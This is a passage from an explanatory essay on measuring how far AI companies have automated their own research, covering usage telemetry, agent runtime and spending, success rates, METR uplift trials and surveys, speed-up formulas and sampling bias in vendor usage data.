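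The team could weight each job by the hours it would take without AI, which brings the share back to 50%. But someone has to estimate those hours, and this method gives full weight to work that nobody would have done by hand. No choice of weights is clearly right, but a reader needs to know them before comparing one company's index with another's. Keeping the weights fixed may be enough for tracking a single company over time.

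Anthropic's figures on computing power give some idea of how uneven automation can be. In a Korean summary for developers, 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, but 12% of the part that went to AI-led work. We can work out from this how much more AI-led the safety research was:

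(AI-led share of safety compute) ÷ (AI-led share of all AI R&D compute) = 12% ÷ 6% = 2

The share of computing power that went to AI-led work was about twice as high in safety research as in AI research in general. These figures cover only one week, and Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the shares don't measure how much effort people put in. Still, an overall figure such as 26% may be an average of very different kinds of research.

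박 also reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This gives a sense of scale, but an agent count is even harder to interpret than a count of lines of code, because one engineer can start a hundred agents for a job that needs three.

### Agent time and cost at OpenAI

OpenAI's September post relies more directly on telemetry. Fortune (2026) called it an unusually granular picture of how far automation has gone inside a leading company. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day at API prices, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects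 or build infrastructure.

OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time.

An average of 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours, as if each researcher kept one agent running day and night. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the number may sound as though each researcher had gained three colleagues. There are also large differences between people that the average doesn't reflect. If nine researchers each ran one agent for a workday and a tenth ran 22, the average would still be 3.1. The gap between $600 and $7,000 suggests that OpenAI's distribution is lopsided too. OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, though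 that count includes subagents started by other agents.

Like turn length, agent runtime falls when a faster model finishes the same jobs sooner, even though AI is doing just as much of the work. Spending at API prices would similarly fall after a price cut, even if use didn't change. It also measures what a customer would pay for the tokens rather than what they cost OpenAI.

In November, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which has sections on agent use relative to the cost of human labour and on how researchers spend their time. The cost comparison relates AI spending to the size of the staff. If a researcher costs $2,000 per working day, for example, the September figures give a ratio of 0.3 for the median researcher and 3.5 for the 90th percentile. A ratio of 3.5 means that the agents' tokens would sell for 3.5 times what the researcher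 costs, not that the agents do 3.5 times as much useful work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, a ratio of 11.5 at the same assumed cost. These are presumably the heaviest users, so the figure can't show how much typical use grew after August.

### What the agents were doing

Epoch had suggested that companies could use its taxonomy to classify their internal usage logs. Within three months, OpenAI used it to sort the tokens that coding agents used between January and August 2026. Use rose in every category. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code, and use for technical help and monitoring runs later rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

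This result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still choose what to work on. But tokens are a bad unit for measuring planning. An agent might use 200,000 tokens to build an evaluation and 50 to recommend cancelling the project. If the researcher followed the recommendation, the agent would have greatly influenced the direction of research, even though planning made up only 0.025% of its tokens. To find out who makes such decisions, OpenAI would need to count decisions, as Anthropic did in its Claude Code study.

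Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence comes from records of requests for human help rather than records of agent use. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Unlike a rise in tokens, a drop in these requests suggests that agents replaced work that people used to do. But this is a narrow kind of work, and better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions.

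OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since the series began in January 2025. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably over the same period. The average could also rise without any increase in total experiments if people who used to run one small experiment a month left that work to colleagues with more agents, because they would no longer count as active experimenters.

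The November post lists experiments and lines of code changed as "outputs". For AI progress, they are closer to inputs, since a company runs experiments to find improvements and most experiments presumably don't find one. Lines changed also differs from Anthropic's measure of lines merged. A count of changes would normally include deletions and rewrites, so an agent that rewrote a function three times could add to the count each time.

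### Success rates and the "research intern"

OpenAI says in the September post that it has met a goal it announced the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term refers to a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

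The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it covers both a system that completes one in five of the multi-day tasks it receives and one that completes nearly all of them, though only the second is much like a good intern. It also allows any amount of human direction. In OpenAI's own data for the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It seems fair to say that agents could do an intern's work by September, but not that a researcher could hand over a three-day task and expect it to be finished.

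The November post gives a success rate for delegated research tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours. This is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all research. The rate will be high if researchers delegate only what they expect to work. As agents improve, people will probably try harder tasks, which could hold the rate down even while agents do more of the research.

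Results also vary a lot with the kind of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If a team's tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the team then delegated four checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

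In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable if the uncertain tasks resemble the others. But if 40 out of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were unclear, the published rate would be 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere between 40% and 80%. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. That rise is better evidence of improvement than the rate in any one month, provided the share of unclear tasks didn't change much.

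Anthropic publishes a similar series for its own staff. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rule for success is strict, as a Claude judge counts a session only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that Claude was better, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem can be short.

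### Time, spending and decisions

In March 2026, before either company published these reports, Chan and colleagues proposed a set of metrics for AI research automation. (One of them, Joe Kwon, also co-wrote Epoch's taxonomy.) Several would use records that a company already has or could easily start to keep, and they avoid some of the problems with counting tokens or lines.

Researchers' time is probably the most informative of these measures. If AI takes over the writing of experiment code, researchers should spend fewer hours writing it and more on whatever AI does badly. OpenAI also predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Time records are more useful alongside agent records. If agents use more tokens on debugging while people spend fewer hours on it, AI is probably replacing human labour. If both rise, there may be more to debug.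 Chan and colleagues expect time records to take somewhat more effort to collect than most of their other measures of automation, and suggest that outside groups could build time-tracking software.

Another of their metrics is the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to computing power and other capital instead of wages:

capital share = capital spending ÷ (capital spending + labour spending)

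A lab that spends $50 million on staff and $50 million on computing has a capital share of 50%. If it replaced half of its staff with agents that cost $10 million to run, it would spend $25 million on staff and $60 million on computing, and its capital share would rise to about 71%. But its capital share would also rise to about 71% (120 out of 170) if it kept all its staff and bought $70 million of extra computing power to train larger models. The number of researchers, another proposed metric, would distinguish the two cases. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together for this kind of reason, and they consider headcount, capital share and the distribution of computing power relatively easy for companies to track. Where the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals.

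OpenAI's September post reports that on 7 August the company restricted where researchers could run its new model Astra, after early evidence that it might have dangerous cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A usage index that covered only Astra would have shown a sharp fall in research activity, even though much of the work had probably moved to other models.

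Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and suggest surveys as one way to collect the data. Counts of code or tokens capture this part of research least well, because a single decision can determine what hundreds of agents do for a month.

*When AI builds itself* describes a related test, which measures how well Claude could make research decisions rather than whether it makes them. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each answer with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best from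 April 2026 won 64%.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, which favours the models. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would do better than her 42% of the time. She would do worse on average if she always followed its advice, but would gain a lot from it if she could tell when she was about to make a mistake.

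## Whether heavier use means faster research

The argument from heavier use of AI to faster AI progress has five premises:

1. Researchers at AI companies are using AI more and more.
2. This use replaces or speeds up work that they would otherwise have had to do.
3. They put the time they save into producing more research.
4. Shortages of computing power, good judgement or experimental results don't hold the extra research back.
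5. More research output makes AI models improve faster.

Usage data support the first premise directly, and few people dispute it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The shift at least suggests that OpenAI values the agents highly, because it could have used the same chips for experiments. The other premises need evidence about what people would have done without AI, which usage records don't contain.

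### How much a partial speed-up helps

AI makes some parts of research much faster and others hardly faster at all. The bottleneck formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, gives the effect on the whole:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time that the affected tasks took before AI, and s is the factor by which AI speeds them up. If programming takes up half of a researcher's 40-hour week (f = 0.5) and AI makes it twice as fast (s = 2), the same work takes her 20 + 10 = 30 hours, a speed-up of 1.33. Even if the programming took no time, the rest would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.

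If the 26% of research work that Claude led in Anthropic's index took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

This ceiling depends on two assumptions that probably don't hold. The first is that the 26% is a share of working time, but the index may weight tasks differently. The second is that AI doesn't help with the rest, but the index rated at least another 64% of the work as "collaborates". If the 26% took no time, AI made that 64% go 1.5 times as fast, and the remaining 10% didn't change, the speed-up would be 1.9.

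The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. A researcher might once have spent a day thinking about which of five methods to try, because coding all five would have taken a week. If an agent can code them in an hour, she can try all five and skip most of the thinking. She can then get more done in a week than the formula predicts, because she has shifted her effort towards the work that has become faster.

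METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Each takes an hour, so she produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she keeps the same division of her day, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. METR distinguishes three ways to measure her uplift:

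- **Uplift on old tasks** compares the time she would need, with and without AI, for what she used to do. Four documents and four pull requests took 8 hours and now take 6, so the uplift is 1.33.
- **Uplift on new tasks** makes the same comparison for what she does now. Four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours without AI and take 8 with it, so the uplift is 1.5.
- **Uplift in value** compares how much her work is worth. If its value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, so the uplift is 1.41.

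The bottleneck formula gives the uplift on old tasks, which is the lowest of the three measures. METR shows that uplift in value generally lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The range widens quickly as AI improves. In a second example, AI makes pull requests five times as fast, and the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

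By the same reasoning, the uplift can exceed the 1.35 ceiling. If AI-led and other work can replace each other as easily as documents and pull requests do in METR's example, a speed-up of s on the AI-led work raises value by a factor of s^0.26. A speed-up of 3.2 would then be enough to reach 1.35, and a speed-up of 10 would give 1.8. But if every experiment needs a fixed amount of human thought, moving effort between the two kinds of work doesn't help, and the ceiling still applies.

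Telemetry records what people do now that they have AI, so it mostly captures new tasks and is likely to overstate uplift in value, sometimes enormously. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it take so little effort. If an agent spends ten minutes building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher two days, the time saving looks huge, but she would never have spent two days on it. Such cases are the main objection to the premise that AI replaces work people would otherwise have had to do. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) work through the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*.

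### Time savings from transcripts

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it, as in the later economic primitives. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

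Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual times. Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude is nearly as good as developers at telling long tasks from short ones, though neither is very good. It also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test didn't check Claude's estimates of how long users had spent with AI, which are the other half of the calculation.

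Randomized trials, which can include the time people spend checking and fixing answers outside the chat, have generally found smaller savings. Anthropic lists trials with results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI made people slower. Some of these trials used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic extrapolated from single conversations to the US economy by applying the time savings to whole O\*NET tasks. METR objects that people choose which parts of a task to give to Claude. A translator might use Claude to translate routine emails five times as fast but still translate contracts by hand. Both count as the same O\*NET task, so Anthropic's method would apply the fivefold speed-up to the contracts too. Failures are another problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecast in January 2026, in the report that first measured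 how often Claude succeeds.

Using a similar method for METR (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output, excluding failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. Deng estimated the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message.

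The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one person to 13-fold for another. Deng treats these as soft upper bounds on uplift, and the details suggest that real uplift was much lower. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates they were checked against, but were usually too long. Deng also had eight pull requests from one staff member checked individually, and tasks that person wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The windows could also miss time someone spent reading code without typing.

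The person with the 13-fold saving had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1 and 1.5. Running several agents may increase what a person gets done, but it may also lead them to start less valuable jobs to keep the agents busy. The transcripts can't show which is happening.

One of Deng's examples shows how easy it is to misuse the bottleneck formula. A researcher spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with Claude, four times as fast as without it. In the formula, f is the share of time that the coding would have taken without AI. Today's coding would have taken 16 hours, or 20 with the meetings, so f is 0.8 and the speed-up is 2.5. Using coding's current share of the day, 0.5, would wrongly give a speed-up of 1.6. The 2.5 figure is still an uplift on new tasks, and it would be worth much less if half of the code was for dashboards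 nobody needed.

### What trials and surveys add

A randomized trial can avoid these guesses about how long work would have taken. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source developers choose tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun that August, with more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero.

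METR considers the second trial unreliable because developers had come to depend on AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Growing use of AI makes its effect harder to measure by experiment.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Task substitution would produce this pattern. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026,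 and they expected 2.5 in March 2027.

These figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

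None of this establishes that people turn saved time into finished research. Six months into Anthropic's trial with social scientists, Claude Code had led them to start more projects but not to produce more papers. Six months may be too short to finish a paper, and an AI company can use a result without writing a paper about it. Still, most usage figures come closer to measuring how much work people start than how much they finish.

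### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks code volume can still show a large gain in output. In July 2026 he argued that, if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what its researchers get done. The argument appears in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

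Kwa models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. He assumes she spent half her time coding before AI, which was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and that AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest version, research output is the square root of code times other work. If she still spends half her time on each, the other work stays the same, and an eightfold increase in code raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

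This version assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two have to go together in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, we get the square-root version, and at higher values more code can increasingly make up for less of everything else. The general formula is

uplift = (½ + ½ · s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where s is how much faster AI makes each hour of coding. Kwa doesn't know s, but he can work out what it must be for code output to rise eightfold:

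| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When more code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. When code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise.

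The figures also seem to rule out a strict bottleneck within the researcher's own work. If her research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even coding that took no time would only double her time for everything else. She could then use at most twice as much code, not eight times as much.

These results all depend on the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share. A share of one third would give an uplift of exactly 2, and a share of one quarter would give about 1.7. Planning, meetings and waiting for experiments could easily have taken more than two thirds of some researchers' time.

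Another objection is that AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing code output by 1.83 to correct for this leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa also tries assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, for example that it speeds up writing throwaway scripts eightfold but critical code only twofold. Together, the two adjustments reduce the uplift to around 2.

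Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code before that rise, and the newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the ones they replaced.

The extra code may also be of little use, even if it isn't padded. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that, after correcting for that, perhaps half of it had very little value. Eight times the code would then be only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift would be 1.6. Kwa's model already allows for extra code being worth less than the first lines, but it assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. They may also code more because agents are fun to use or managers notice the output.

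Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. His model probably shows that an eightfold rise in code is hard to explain without a substantial gain. Whether the gain is above or below 2 depends on the starting share of coding and the value of the extra code, both of which Anthropic could measure.

### Compute, judgement and experiments

Researchers who use agents to prepare experiments faster may just wait longer for results, because AI experiments need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A team with enough chips for ten experiments a week can still run only ten, even if agents let it prepare forty.

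But the team could choose the best ten of the forty, test ideas at a smaller scale first, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. More labour can therefore help even when computing power is fixed, though the available data don't settle how much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could substitute for computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two became complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

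This difference matters a lot for the premise that nothing holds the extra research back. If small experiments are informative, researchers can test ideas cheaply, and more labour speeds up research considerably. But if ideas have to be tested on models close to the largest ones, each test becomes more expensive as models grow, and a lab with more chips may not be able to run more tests.

Good judgement may also be scarce. Choosing the best ten of forty proposals takes a person longer than choosing from ten. But this bottleneck can ease as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. In the bottleneck formula, the first effect is like raising s and the second is like raising f. If AI does half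 of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.8. Doing that half 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up only to about 2, while doing 80% of the work ten times as fast raises it to 3.6.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's use of computing power, training would still need half as much as before. They think AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new models, where checking takes many.

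There is no strong evidence that such a limit is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns when it examined Anthropic in the autumn. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) discuss possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that a long and rapid acceleration is possible, not that it is likely.

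### What a fourfold gain would imply

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic said that surveyed staff had reported a productivity uplift of around 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what would follow if that figure were literally true.

Redwood takes a fourfold uplift to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. It calls this serial labour acceleration. Its model for progress in AI software is

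software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same computing power, four times the labour speed makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up in this calculation. AI progress as a whole would then go about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓). The same equation can convert other estimates of uplift:

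| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Software progress | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood's own guess for Anthropic | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, taken literally | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double AI progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |

These results depend heavily on the exponents. Redwood considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

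A real fourfold uplift would have made Redwood expect full automation much sooner, mainly because it would mean that models were already more capable than Redwood had thought, and only partly because progress would be faster. Redwood's median estimate for AI that can automate coding would have fallen from about 4 years to 1.3, and its estimate for AI that matches people at AI research from 5 years to 2.5.

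Redwood didn't believe the literal reading, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. The staff may have been answering a different question, such as how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. That is close to METR's uplift on new tasks, which can be 4 even when the uplift in value is much smaller. Redwood also warned against inferring uplift from the share of work that AI does. An AI that does 90% of the work may be far less useful than making everyone ten times faster, because people still have to decide what it should do and understand the results.

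Anthropic said in the system card that doubling AI progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was 4, doubling would take an uplift of about 40. Under Redwood's model, it would take only 5.3. Getting 40 from Redwood's equation would require lowering the exponent on labour from 0.55 to about 0.25, below the range Redwood finds plausible. Anthropic may have a different model or may not have meant the 4 literally. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and explain its reasoning.

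Faster progress could also reinforce itself, because better models make researchers more productive at building still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this effect has to be to keep accelerating progress without more staff or computing power. They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, if a one-point gain raised research productivity by 15%, the extra research would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, adding roughly another point. Below 15%, each round would add less than the one before, and the effect would fade.

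They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point by assuming the fourfold uplift is accurate and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Since they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, the true average is probably lower still. Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift would give about 3%. But the gain per point could have risen recently without changing the average. A gain of 3% per point for the first eight points and 15% for the last eight would also multiply to almost 4, and would mean that Anthropic had already reached the threshold.

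AI progress can speed up well before that threshold. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Redwood's equation, doubling software progress takes a labour uplift of 3.5 if computing power stays the same, but only 2 if computing power also doubles. However, if Anthropic added computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for some of the acceleration that came from computing power.

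## How representative the data are

People use the indices to learn about at least three populations, and a sample can represent one of them well and another very badly. Economists mostly want to know about all use of AI. Someone studying how AI is changing programming or science needs a sample of all software and research work, including the work people still do without AI. For the automation of AI research, the relevant population is the staff who develop new models at a few leading companies.

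*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of people who use OpenAI's products by Codex's share of the output tokens each group got from Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. The share was 16.5% for people with personal accounts, 63.3% for people with business accounts and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. Usage by OpenAI's staff is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary customers work, and vice versa.

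The error from leaving people out depends on how many they are and how different they are:

sample average − target average = (share of the target left out) × (average of those covered − average of those left out)

Suppose an index covers 60% of coding sessions and misses the other 40%. If half of the covered sessions and 90% of the missed ones are automated, the true automation share is 66%, so the index is 16 points too low (0.4 × (50 − 90) = −16). Sampling more sessions of the kind it covers wouldn't correct this error. With a million conversations, the margin of error from chance alone is already about a tenth of a percentage point.

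No developer's usage data can cover all software and research work, because telemetry exists only where someone used AI. A chemist who never uses AI appears in no index. If half of these chemists started using Claude just as their colleagues already do, chemistry might change a lot, but the automation share for chemists' conversations would stay the same.

### What the samples leave out

The measured share of software work depends heavily on which vendor's data are used. Programming made up 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. In the founding study of Claude.ai, by Handa and colleagues, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations.

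Part of this gap comes from definitions. Computer and mathematical occupations cover more than programming. Handa and colleagues also filtered out conversations unrelated to any job, while ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. If all the programming messages were for work, they would make up around 15% of work messages, still less than half of Claude's share. The difference in units probably doesn't explain the rest, because OpenAI counted messages, which should if anything make programming look more common.

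Claude's customers therefore seem to include far more programmers. This makes Claude's usage data a poor guide to AI use as a whole, especially since more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). However, having many programmers in the sample is an advantage for studying software work.

The 4.2% also covers only consumer plans. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the same vendor's active personal-account users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of its business users. Free and paid consumer accounts also differ. Only paying Claude.ai users can choose any class of model, and Anthropic found that they used Opus, its most capable class at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks in February 2026. A sample with more free users would probably make AI look less capable.

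Even within one plan, the result depends on whether each person or each token counts equally. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens, because engineers who use it generate much more text than those who don't. The average better shows how many engineers have changed how they work, while the total better shows how much agents are producing.

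Some samples include only people who gave permission. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long Codex requests would take an experienced person, using a small random sample of personal accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data. The share of users who sent at least one request that, by their estimate, would take such a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample contained no business accounts, and people with confidential code are probably less likely to let OpenAI train on their data.

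Anthropic's API data cover requests sent directly to the company, including those from Claude Code. They exclude customers who use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to a footnote in Anthropic's March 2026 report. Many of these customers are presumably large companies that already buy their computing from Amazon or Google.

The timing of a sample can matter as much as its coverage. Anthropic took its November 2025 sample just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and its February 2026 sample in the same week as it released Opus 4.6. People may give a new model unusually hard tasks to see what it can do, so part of any difference between the two reports could be a launch effect. Usage also varies with the calendar. In the daily data from Anthropic's June 2026 report, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an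 average day in May. In Claude Code, requests about designing AI agents became more common at weekends, while requests about backend architecture became less common. Analysts can use daily samples to remove such effects from new data, but they can't correct the older one-week samples this way.

Geography affects the mix of tasks. Anthropic found that coding made up over half of Claude.ai use in India in August 2025, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude contribute nothing to the data. For AI research, the most important of these is China, where DeepSeek and several other leading developers are based. If an engineer there reached Claude through a VPN, Anthropic's September 2025 method would exclude the conversation. Some of the records included may not come from ordinary users. Utah ranked second to Washington, DC in use per person, but Anthropic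 suspected that a notable fraction of Utah's use was coordinated abuse. Anthropic checked that the suspected abuse wasn't driving its results.

AI vendors have no record of use when people run a model on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and use it without sending the developer any messages. People who study the inner workings of models or retrain them often need access to the parameters, so the gap is probably larger for AI research than for most office work. The gap can also make trends misleading. If a company moved its routine requests from Claude to a cheaper open-weight model, Anthropic's records would show less routine automation, even though the company was automating as much as before.

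People who stop using a product drop out of its usage records. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 3 points higher on the same tasks. They may have learned to use Claude better, but the gap could also arise because less successful users left. For example, if half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and half of the less successful group then quits, the average success rate rises from 70% to 73% without anyone improving. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

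### When coding leaves the chat window

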